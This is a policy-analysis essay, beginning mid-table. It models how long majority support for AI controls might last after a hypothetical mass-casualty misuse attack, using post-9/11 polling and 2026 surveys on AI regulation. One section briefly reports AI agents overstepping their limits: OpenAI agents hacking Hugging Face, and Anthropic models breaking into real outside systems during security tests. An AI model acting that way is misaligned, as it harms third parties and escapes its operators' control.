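| Special airport checks for Arabs, including citizens | 58% | 53% |
| Special identity cards for Arabs, including citizens | 49% | 46% |
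| Making it easier to read mail or tap phones secretly | 33% | 25% |
| Random police searches of people on the street | 29% | 29% |

Support for the measures fell by an average of about 5 points in almost four years, and their order changed only at the bottom, where secret surveillance fell below random street searches. Only 497 people answered these questions in 2005, so only the 7- and 8-point drops are clearly larger than chance. There is also no reading from shortly before the London bombings, so the attacks could have raised some of these figures, as they may have raised the Harris ones by 2006.

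Large majorities also supported new measures that placed little burden on people. Police had begun searching bags on public transit in several cities, and 85% of voters told Fox they would be fine with having their own bags searched. Only 9% called the searches a violation of civil liberties.

Opinion of the government's existing policies changed the most. In January 2010, after the attempted airliner bombing, the share who told Pew that policy did not go far enough to protect the country was 18 points higher than in 2009. After the San Bernardino attack, the share who thought policy went too far in restricting liberties was the lowest in five years (Pew Research Center, 2015). In a Quinnipiac poll that month, 59% said "not far enough" and 29% said "too far" (International Business Times, 2015).

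That lead lasted fourteen months at most. By February 2017, 52% told Quinnipiac that policy went too far and 38% that it did not go far enough, according to PollingReport. Donald Trump had just taken office and was defending a ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, so distrust of the new government probably contributed to the shift as much as fading memories of the attacks.

### Fear without a rise in trust

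Later attacks raised fear without raising trust in government, which may also help explain why Americans did not become more willing to trade liberty for security. In the autumn of 2001 Americans had become more afraid but also much more trusting of their government, and people who trusted it were more willing to give up liberties.

A week after the 2005 London bombings, Pew found that 49% approved of Bush's handling of terrorist threats, down from 62% in January. Gallup's editor Frank Newport had expected support for Bush and his policies to rise in the short term. Ratings of the government's success in reducing the threat had not changed. In December 2015, those ratings were negative for the first time since 9/11, and Riffkin reported that trust in the government to protect people from terrorism was the lowest Gallup had measured.

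In 2015, Republicans and Democrats also differed from the start, whereas both had rallied behind the president for months after 9/11. Between November and December, the share naming terrorism as the top problem rose from 4% to 24% among Republicans but only from 3% to 9% among Democrats.

However, the British evidence is a reason not to overstate the role of trust. Trust in government did not rise measurably in the week after the London bombings, yet support for tougher measures grew in the following weeks.

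### Shootings and the pandemic

Attention also faded quickly after mass shootings that few people saw as terrorism. In May 1999, a month after two students killed 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado, 10% of Americans told Gallup that guns were the country's top problem. By the following January, 1% did. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012, the share reached 7%, then fell below 1% within a year. Support for gun laws did not necessarily fall along with attention, just as support for airport screening outlasted attention to terrorism.

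The COVID-19 pandemic differed from 9/11 because the danger continued for years and the restrictions affected nearly everyone. Most Americans supported stay-at-home orders in the spring of 2020, but Republicans soon became much less supportive than Democrats. By contrast, four months after 9/11, the parties differed by only 8 points on Pew's question about giving up liberties. The pandemic is a poor basis for estimating the half-life of public support because infections rose and fell in waves and the rules differed from state to state. Support could drop because the danger had eased or because people had tired of the rules.

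## What controls on AI do Americans already support?

Most Americans already support binding safety rules for AI companies, and most want AI development to slow down. Far fewer want to stop it when polls also offer slowing down as an option. Pollsters have published little about rules on ordinary users, such as identity checks. After 9/11, how long a measure kept majority support depended mostly on how much support it started with, so today's figures are the baseline for judging how opinion might move after a mass-casualty misuse event, an attack in which people use an AI system to kill many others.

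*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults from 24–28 September 2026. Of those surveyed, 64% thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But few people would argue against human control, so questions that name a rule or mention its drawbacks make a better baseline.

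### Rules on companies

Support for safety rules stays high even when pollsters mention that the rules could slow AI down. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development." Gallup got a similar result in 2025, though it did not ask which rules people had in mind. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters in a Fox News poll chose caution over staying ahead of other countries.

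Other questions drew smaller majorities. The next table adds results from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, and from AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a survey by an advocacy group:

| Poll | Date | Sample | What people judged | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
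| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows AI | 86% | 9% |
| Gallup | 2025 | Adults | Keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slows AI | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News | December 2025 | Registered voters | A careful approach, instead of rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80% | about 20% |
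| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July 2026 | 1,320 adults | Whether the government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | 30% (about right or too much) |
| AI Policy Institute (advocacy group) | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Required review, instead of voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Rutgers | 5 July–1 August 2026 | 5,154 adults, not randomly chosen | Strict regulation because of AI's risks, instead of minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% | 25% |

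The wording probably explains much of the 27-point gap between the top and bottom rows. Someone who wants moderate rules could easily say yes to Quinnipiac's question but might hesitate to call for "strict" regulation. Rutgers also gave respondents a reason to prefer the other side.

The AI Policy Institute found a larger majority for mandatory standards, 78% to 8%, when the alternative was no regulation. That comparison was lopsided because the first option described standards meant to prevent AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, while the second put all responsibility on users. The choice between required and voluntary review was fairer. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also reports that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

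On 29 September President Trump announced an agreement under which the AI industry would police itself and outside safety assessments would be voluntary rather than required, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Quinnipiac had finished interviewing two days earlier, so its 86% figure does not measure opinion of the agreement.

These questions cover standards and reviews in general, not whether people would support licensing developers or holding companies legally liable for harm their systems cause. Opinion is clearer on disclosure. In the Rutgers survey, 76% wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants, and 77% wanted schools to do the same for students. Fewer than 6% disagreed with either requirement. Between 45% and 54% would keep AI entirely out of decisions on hiring, loans, college admission,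 parole or medical priority.

### Rules on users

No known national poll from 2025 or 2026 covers checking AI users' identities, monitoring their chats or limiting openly available models. The post-9/11 record would be most useful for understanding opinion on these controls, because they most resemble the surveillance powers of 2001, but without polls there is no baseline of current support.

Other results offer only indirect evidence, and it is mixed. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. People with the first worry have a reason to want checks on users. But in the Annenberg survey, 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that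 majorities thought AI would put their personal information at risk. Those people might well object to anyone reading their chats, or they might just want tighter rules on companies.

Rules on AI users would affect most of the country. By the summer of 2026, 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool and 27% used AI every day, according to Rutgers. The nearest precedent for monitoring AI chats is government monitoring of "your" phone calls and e-mails, which only about a quarter of people accepted in Pew's polls after 9/11. Support for chat monitoring might start about as low, but that is a guess based on a different technology.

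### Slowing down or stopping

Estimates of support for halting AI development range from about a fifth of the public to almost two-thirds. Two of the three come from advocacy groups, the AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute (2025):

| Poll | Date | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute (advocacy group) | June 2026 | A ban on systems more powerful than today's, or mandatory standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
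| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Which of four paces US companies should follow | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Future of Life Institute (advocacy group) | Published October 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds in favor |

The results may differ partly because the polls offered different alternatives. In the first two, people who wanted AI to slow down or follow rules could choose that instead of a halt. The Future of Life Institute reported support for a pause separately from support for slow, heavily regulated development, which nearly three-quarters of respondents favored. The two shares add up to far more than 100%, so many respondents seem to have backed both. The phrase "until safety is proven" also makes a halt sound temporary, while a ban may sound permanent.

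A halt is probably the first choice of 20% to 30% of Americans, and many more would accept one, so whether support for a pause starts above or below 50% depends on the question asked. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Competition with other countries could make a halt harder to sustain. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. Claims Journal noted that it was unclear how people ranked this against safety, although 81% put safety ahead of innovation. In the Fox News question from December 2025, people chose between caution and racing countries like China, and caution won easily. But the cautious option was only a "careful approach," which is much less restrictive than a halt. In May 2026, 1,002 registered voters split almost evenly on whether the United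 States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation (51%) or act independently (49%) (Fox News, 2026).

Opposition to data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, is growing faster than support for regulation. In the Annenberg survey, the share who opposed new ones in their area rose from 49% in February–March to 61% in June–July. The second wave re-interviewed 93% of the people from the first, so the rise is unlikely to come from a different mix of respondents. Quinnipiac found a smaller rise, from 65% in March to 72% in September. Its figures may be higher because the two polls offered different answer options, since about a quarter of Annenberg's respondents chose "neither" in the summer. More data-center bans would slow AI down, but Claims Journal attributes the backlash to rising electricity prices, so people who oppose a local data center don't necessarily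 want less AI.

### How much do people think about AI?

Hardly anyone names AI as the country's main problem. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no separate category for AI. The closest one, "advancement of computers/technology," drew 1% in August and September 2026 and no more than 1% in any month since March. In September, 31% named an economic problem and 30% named the government. Some people who worry about AI may have mentioned jobs instead, but unemployment also drew only 1%.

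The public's low attention to AI suggests that many people support AI rules without thinking about them much. That attention could still surge, as mentions of terrorism did after 9/11.

Fears about jobs and data centers helped make AI a key issue in the November 2026 midterms, according to Claims Journal, and many candidates from both parties ran against its expansion. It is unclear how many voters chose a candidate for that reason.

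Many people also know less about AI than they think. In the Rutgers survey, 59% said they understood the basics of how it works. But people asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate got an average of 48% right, about what guessing would produce. As with the Patriot Act, some poll answers may depend heavily on how the interviewer describes the policy.

### Party, and use of AI

Majorities of both parties support regulation, but the gap between them varies widely. The table adds two polls, from YouGov (2026) and from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026):

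| View | Poll | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup, 2025 | 88% | 79% | 79% |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| AI should be strictly regulated | Rutgers, July 2026 | 62% | | 57% |
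| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 76% | | 54% |

The parties were 5 points apart on the pace of AI in YouGov's poll and 22 points apart in AP-NORC's four months later. Republicans may have followed Trump, who had spoken against slowing AI down, but polls from two different pollsters are weak evidence of a trend. Annenberg had already found a 22-point gap on regulation by July. The share of Republicans who said there was "too little" regulation rose from 53% to 58% between Annenberg's two waves, so they were not turning against regulation at that point.

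Support for regulating AI varies little with how much people use it. In the Annenberg survey, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month, a gap that could be due to chance. The two groups differed far more in how they expected AI to affect the country over the next ten years. Heavy users were evenly divided, with 29% expecting it to be good and 29% expecting it to be bad, while 9% of non-users expected benefits and 54% expected harm.

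### Wanting rules from a government people distrust

Americans want the government to regulate AI but doubt it will do it well. In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). In the same survey, 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In May, 67% of respondents told CBS News (2026) that the government probably or certainly would not make sure people use AI appropriately.

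In September, 74% of respondents told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The news site Semafor reported a Gallup poll for Bentley University in which 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Distrust of companies may be why people favor regulation by a government they also distrust. Likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred standards led by government to standards led by companies, 62% to 24%.

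Neither party has much of an advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of it.

Democrats and Republicans have also swapped attitudes to AI and its regulators. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. According to Rutgers, the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% between late 2024 and August 2026, while the Republican share rose from 45% to 56%. A Republican took over the White House during that period, which may explain both shifts. Similar majorities in both parties still wanted strict regulation.

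### Did the break-ins of 2026 change opinion?

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, and Meta and Google confirmed similar cases. The public's reaction is the closest thing so far to a real test of how it would respond to a deadly attack, but it is a poor guide because nobody died.

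The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asked in March and again in late September whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% said more harm, little changed from March. Views on the pace of AI look equally steady. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who thought it was too fast at 63% in February. The share was 71% in a YouGov poll in early May and 64% in an AP-NORC poll in September. The questions differed, so these polls could have missed a small rise, but they show no sign of a large one.

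YouGov's September article, by contrast, described concern as rising quickly. The break-ins may have contributed, but so may other news from the same weeks, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's promise to slow development of the most advanced models.

The Annenberg figures are a good measure of support for AI regulation just before Anthropic's first disclosure. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% in February–March to 68% in June–July, a change that could be due to chance. Pew Research Center (2026) also found opinion steady before the disclosures, with 52% more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, up from 50% a year earlier. If Annenberg repeats its question, the result should show whether the break-ins changed support for regulation.

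A split-sample experiment like Brooks and Manza's on terrorism could isolate the effect of an attack. I know of no experiment that describes an AI disaster and measures the change in support for regulation, though someone may have run one.

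## How long would support for strict AI controls last after a mass-casualty attack?

Most Americans would probably go on supporting binding rules for AI companies for years after such an attack, mainly because most support them already. Majority support for monitoring what ordinary people type into chatbots might never form, and if it did, it would probably last a few months at most. There has not yet been a mass-casualty event involving AI misuse, so both estimates are inferences from polls taken after 9/11 and other attacks.

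The estimates assume that a single attack on American soil kills thousands of people and that officials say within days that the attackers relied on an AI system. Support is measured by the majority window, which is how long a majority favors strict AI controls, counted from the day of the attack. Public attention is measured by its half-life instead, because even terrorism never reached a majority on Gallup's question about the country's top problem.

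### A model of fading support

The simplest model treats support as a baseline plus a jump that shrinks at a steady rate:

support at time t = baseline + jump × 2^(−t ÷ half-life)

The jump is the excess just after the attack. As before, the majority lasts for half-life × log₂(jump ÷ (50 − baseline)).

In Pew's polling, support for giving up civil liberties rose 26 points after 9/11, and that increase had a half-life of about 4.3 years. If support for AI controls followed the same pattern, a measure with 29% support before the attack would rise to 55% and keep its majority for 4.3 × log₂(26 ÷ 21), or about 1.3 years. A measure that started at 40% would rise to 66% and keep its majority for 4.3 × log₂(26 ÷ 10), or about 5.9 years. A measure that already had majority support would keep it, because in this model support never falls below its pre-attack baseline.

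Pew's polls are a check on the first result, since 29% was the real baseline. The majority on Pew's question lasted eight or nine months after the attacks, compared with sixteen months in the model. The model's decline is too slow because its half-life is an average over more than five years, and nearly all of the real decline came in the first three years.

A half-life of one year, by contrast, is too short. With a baseline of 29%, majority support would end in under four months, but Pew still found 55% support four months after the attacks. A half-life of about 2.4 years would give the correct figure of nine months, but only because it was chosen to fit that figure.

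A third version copies the path of Pew's polls up to 2007. Support holds steady for four months, then falls toward a plateau 11 points above the baseline, with the gap halving every nine months. The table shows how long a majority would last in each version after a 26-point jump:

| Baseline | Just after the attack | Half-life of 4.3 years | Half-life of 1 year | Fast fall to a plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
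| 29% | 55% | 1.3 years | 4 months | 9 months |
| 35% | 61% | 3.4 years | 10 months | 21 months |
| 40% | 66% | 5.9 years | 17 months | no end (settles at 51%) |
| 45% | 71% | 10.2 years | 2.4 years | no end (settles at 56%) |

The versions differ most on measures that start just short of a majority. If support settles on a plateau, any measure that starts above 39% keeps its majority while the plateau lasts. But Pew's plateau ended in spring 2009, when willingness temporarily fell back to its 1990s level, and a majority that depended on the plateau would have disappeared then.

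The size of the jump may matter more than the half-life. No later attack is known to have moved American opinion on civil liberties by anywhere near 26 points. With a jump of 10 points, only measures that started above 40% would gain a majority. A measure that started at 45% would keep its majority for one year or 4.3 years, depending on which half-life is right. The London bombings of 2005 raised British support for security measures by about 40% of a standard deviation. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would lift support for a measure from 40% to roughly 56%.

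### How long attention would last

Attention would probably fade long before support for most controls did. The share of Americans who named terrorism as the top problem rose after 9/11 and took eight or nine months to fall halfway back. After the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, this took only about a month. A reasonable estimate for a new attack is one to nine months, probably near the upper end if thousands of people died. Personal fear would fall faster at first, dropping halfway back within about a month, and then level off.

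Polls might show few Americans naming AI as the country's main problem, even while an AI-assisted attack dominated the news. Someone frightened by an engineered virus could tell Gallup that the main problem was terrorism or disease and never mention AI.

### Controls on ordinary users

The closest precedent for monitoring AI chats is the monitoring of phone calls and e-mails. In the Harris polls, this monitoring lost majority support within six months, and probably within about eleven weeks. With Pew's wording, which mentioned "your" calls and e-mails, support was only 26% in the week of the attacks. That figure already included any jump the attacks caused, so adding another 26 points to it would be a mistake.

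Support for chat monitoring could therefore plausibly last from zero to nine months. Zero is likely if pollsters ask people about their own chats. The best guess is about three months if pollsters describe the monitoring as a way to catch attackers. Support would last nine months only if it faded as slowly as the general willingness to give up liberties did after 9/11.

Public support for identity checks on AI users might hold up much better. In Pew's polls, 57% still supported a national identity card five years after 9/11, perhaps because showing a card reveals little. People may regard an identity check by a chatbot company as no worse than showing a driver's license. But if they realize that the check ties their name to everything they have typed, the wiretap precedent fits better. Majority support could last for years or never form, and without a baseline there is no good way to tell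 which is more likely.

### Controls on companies and suspects

Rules for companies start with majority support, so they stay above 50% indefinitely in every version of the model. The record after 9/11 gives some support for this. Eight of the ten measures on the Harris list stayed above 50% in every poll that asked about them, though Harris stopped asking about three of the eight after February 2004. Airport screening has kept majority support for two decades. Monitoring people under suspicion was also popular years after the attacks, at least when the question did not mention warrants. Five years is a cautious lower limit for how long majority support for both kinds of controls would last, and it may last indefinitely.

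Recent polls put the baseline for company rules well above half. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% want more regulation of AI and 12% want less. MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports that 74% of voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate it. The next table applies the estimates to these and earlier baselines:

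| Control | Support before any attack | Estimated majority window |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards for companies | 86% | Five years or more |
| Regulation by a bipartisan agency | 74% of voters | Five years or more |
| Required review instead of voluntary review | 65% of likely voters | Five years or more |
| Strict regulation instead of minimal regulation | 59% | Five years or more |
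| A pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds | Five years or more, on this wording |
| A halt or ban, with milder options on offer | 21% to 30% | None to about 20 months |
| Identity checks on users | No known poll | None to several years |
| Monitoring users' chats | No known poll | None to nine months |

Support for a halt is the hardest to predict. If 21% favor one before the attack, a 26-point jump raises support only to 47%. If 30% do, support reaches 56% and stays above half for four and a half to twenty months, depending on the jump's half-life. But polls about a pause "until safety is proven" might show a majority throughout.

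The model also assumes a constant baseline, but support for AI controls may change even without an attack. Navigator Research found that support for more regulation had risen 6 points since December 2025. At that rate, support for a particular control would go from 40% to a majority in about a year and a half. However, that rate comes from only two polls, and support on Annenberg's similar question rose just 3 points between its two waves in 2026, which could be chance.

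Baseline support for a policy can also fall, as it did for warrantless monitoring of foreign calls between 2013 and 2023. Rules for AI companies might also lose support if people blamed the rules for making popular AI tools worse or more expensive.

### What could lengthen or shorten the windows?

Further attacks could revive support for strict controls after it had faded. In the Harris polls, support for monitoring phones and e-mail rose from 37% in June 2005 to 52% in July 2006, probably because of the London bombings. AI misuse may be easier to repeat than a hijacking, since other people could obtain the same model.

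On the other hand, answers to Pew's general question about giving up liberties hardly changed after later attacks. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), an essay whose writers want to halt the development of more capable AI, argues that people can get used to harm that grows gradually. It cites cyberattacks, where each incident might be only a little worse than the last. Repeated attacks on the scale of 9/11 would be much harder to get used to. They would matter most for support for controls on users, because majority support for rules for companies doesn't depend on a new shock.

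Low trust in government is more likely to reduce support for controls on users than for rules on companies. Trust doubled in the months around 9/11, and people who trusted the government were more willing to give up liberties. In the 2020s, trust was lower than it had been before 9/11, and there was no similar rally after the attacks of 2015. Without a rally, support for letting the government read people's chats might rise only a little.

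Support for regulating AI seems to depend less on trust. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries and asked how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. Those who saw AI as a high risk or knew more about it were more supportive, but political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference. Respondents also rated different designs for AI regulation, and even the less popular ones scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. The study measured opinion at only one point in time, so it can't show what happens when trust collapses, but it suggests that an attack would raise support for rules mainly by making AI look more dangerous. Americans may also prefer rules that the government does not run. Navigator Research found that they most trusted independent experts from outside the government and the industry to regulate AI.

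Republicans and Democrats would probably divide sooner than they did after 9/11. Four months after those attacks, they were only 8 points apart on Pew's question. In September 2026, without an attack, they were 22 points apart on the pace of AI. President Trump has also made AI development central to his economic agenda, so a Republican who wanted strict controls might have to disagree with the president, whereas in 2001 the president was asking for new powers.

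Support might last longer because the parties agree on some goals. According to Labow, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control and to protecting workers. They differ more on competition with other countries, the issue that matters most for a halt. Navigator Research found that majorities of Democrats (74%), independents (56%) and Republicans (61%) support more regulation.

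A partisan split ends majority support for an AI control only if the majority is small. If Republicans are two-fifths of the public and their support drops by 20 points while everyone else's stays the same, national support falls by 8 points. That would reduce support for a control from 55% to 47%, but a control that started at 86% would still have 78%.

Widespread daily use of AI is another reason to expect resistance. Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that roughly one in four adults used chatbots daily. Of the 1,330 people in the February–March wave of Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), 546 were heavy users of AI and 195 were non-users. Most Americans in 2001 rarely flew, and hardly any noticed bank monitoring, but many would notice a chatbot that refused more questions or demanded identification.

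Resistance from regular AI users could be modest, judging by airport screening. Most Americans supported body scanners in 2010, including most regular flyers. Most heavy AI users also want more regulation, though they are slightly less likely to want it than other people. But they were asked about regulation in general, and people who want strict rules for OpenAI may feel differently about limits on their own use.

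### Would people blame AI?

All of these windows apply only if the public knows AI was involved. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that people might not know this after a pandemic. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19 and where the 1918 flu began. Even if investigators proved that somebody had made a virus, they would still have to show that AI had helped in a way that mattered.

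The AI company's records might show whether AI was involved, but the essay lists several reasons they might not. The company might not have kept the conversations, or might prefer to hide them. An attacker could spread the work over several accounts and models, or avoid monitored services. Cyberattacks are easier to trace to AI because they can move faster than any human could. Still, AI's role in the July 2026 cyberattack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota was unconfirmed when the essay appeared.

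Delay alone could erode much of the support. If attention has a half-life of eight and a half months, as it roughly did after 9/11, about 60% of the increase in attention remains after a six-month investigation. If the half-life is one month, as in 2015, less than 2% remains. Investigations can also take years. The FBI did not publicly name the scientist it held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters until 2008.

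Some investigations would be faster. Attackers make mistakes, and police who seized a computer with the attacker's AI chats on it could establish AI's role within days. A published transcript might also do more to turn people against AI than any expert report.

Even a clear link between AI and the attack would not guarantee a backlash against AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests that people might want more AI, for instance to design vaccines or defend computer networks. If a hostile country carried out the attack, people might blame that country instead of the technology. But Mueller and Stewart argue that fear lasted after 9/11 because people saw a hidden foreign enemy. Together, the two arguments imply that a foreign attacker could make fear last for decades while adding little support for AI controls.

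After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, people did blame the technology. The accident caused no immediate deaths, but the United States approved no new commercial reactors until 2012, according to The Option Space, a newsletter that compared several past disasters. Rising costs also contributed to the halt. But a reactor had clearly caused the accident, and unlike AI, reactors were not something many Americans used directly every day.

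### The argument over "warning shots"

Writers on AI policy often call a disaster that alerts people to greater dangers a "warning shot," and they disagree about whether one would help. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that one could, because policies that look politically impossible now, such as pauses and mandatory oversight, may be open to discussion only after a concrete incident. The jump in Pew's polls after 9/11 is some evidence for this view.

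Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, uses COVID-19 to argue the opposite. The pandemic killed millions of people, yet governments did not agree to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, and the US government kept funding it. Soares expects restraint on AI to be much harder to achieve, because AI has enormous economic interests behind it, while only a few researchers had a stake in gain-of-function work.

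Critics replied that COVID-19 is only one example and pointed to strong government responses to 9/11, the Y2K bug and the risk of asteroid impacts. One defender of Soares answered that advanced AI is a harder problem than any of these, so a government could match its best past performance and still fail.

The exchange is mostly about what governments can do rather than what the public would want. However, one commenter thought the $30 billion that the Biden administration originally sought for pandemic preparedness was lost partly because nobody had worked to build grassroots support. If that is right, COVID-19 is only weak evidence that public demand has no effect, because there was little organized demand.

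People might also draw a different lesson from an attack than advocates of a halt hope. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that any AI disaster humanity could learn from would almost certainly involve a system far less capable than the ones its writers fear most. After a misuse attack in particular, people might reasonably conclude that the problem was who had access to AI, and favor checks on users and limits on openly available models over a halt to training. More Americans already worry about people using AI to harm humanity than about AI doing so on its own.

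A shock can even speed up a technology. *Warning shots* cites Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957, as proof that institutions respond to shocks. Within a year Congress had passed a law that put billions of dollars into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. But the United States responded by racing the Soviet Union, and an AI attack from China or Russia could easily have the same result.

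*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* objects to relying on disasters. It calls it a fantasy to expect easy support after a disaster, and callous to hope for one. The polls partly bear out the first criticism. Support came easily after 9/11, but support for the most intrusive measures was gone within months.

### Does public opinion set the pace?

How much these windows matter depends on whether governments follow public opinion. Mueller and Stewart think they largely do. In a Cato Institute paper, they argue that public fear was the main force behind the counterterrorism measures after 2001, and that politicians and the media responded to that fear more than they created it.

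Their best evidence is that officials who tried to calm the public failed. In the summer of 2001, Americans became alarmed about shark attacks despite officials' reassurances, and the officials ended up banning shark feeding. In early 2015, President Obama said the Islamic State did not threaten the country's existence. A year later, 77% of people who had followed the issue said it did.

In *Freedom and Order*, Rubin (2011) gives presidents and prime ministers the leading role. In this account, a surge of fear creates an opportunity to restrict liberties, and the leader decides whether to use it and how to describe the threat, though the public and the legislature can limit what the leader gets. Rubin compares cases where restrictive laws passed, where legislators blocked them and where leaders never sought them. In Israel, for example, Yitzhak Rabin largely avoided new limits on liberties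 during the Oslo peace process, while Ariel Sharon passed several during the second Palestinian uprising.

The polls fit Rubin's account better on the content of the laws. Three days after the 2001 attacks, only a third of Americans wanted to make it easier for the authorities to secretly read mail or tap phones. Six weeks later the Patriot Act widened the government's wiretapping powers anyway. The reverse happened in Britain, where support for limits on suspects' rights was still higher in the autumn of 2005 than before the London bombings, but members of Tony Blair's party helped block 90-day detention.

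Mueller and Stewart's examples show that leaders have trouble reducing fear, but they don't show that the public chooses policy. Mueller and Stewart also note that few officials, if any, have lost their jobs because of a terrorist attack. If so, politicians may have had more freedom to resist public pressure than they believed. But Rubin's cases differ in many ways besides the leader. For example, people were much more frightened after 9/11 than after Oklahoma City, which could explain why Congress moved so much faster.

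The two accounts overlap. Fear probably determines whether a government has to act, and leaders have more say over what it does. Preparation also matters. The Option Space points out that countries agreed on two binding treaties within five months of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in 1986, largely because an international agency with the experts and lawyers to draft them already existed. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 had the same official severity rating but led only to a non-binding plan.

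AI policy in 2026 shows that majority support can achieve little when few people consider an issue a priority. In September the president and industry leaders agreed on voluntary measures, which took the place of new federal rules, according to Claims Journal. At the time, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards, but hardly anyone named AI as the country's top problem. An attack would change that for some months, which would be the best time to turn existing support into law.

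Leaders might also act without waiting for the public. Another essay titled *Warning shots* argues that politicians could delay acting on most past disasters because their own lives were not at risk. AI could threaten them personally, so they might treat it as they would a possible war. The essay compares AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognized before anyone had detonated one.

A law can survive without majority support, as Section 702 did until 2026. A law on AI users enacted in the first weeks after an attack could likewise remain in force for years after most people stopped supporting it.
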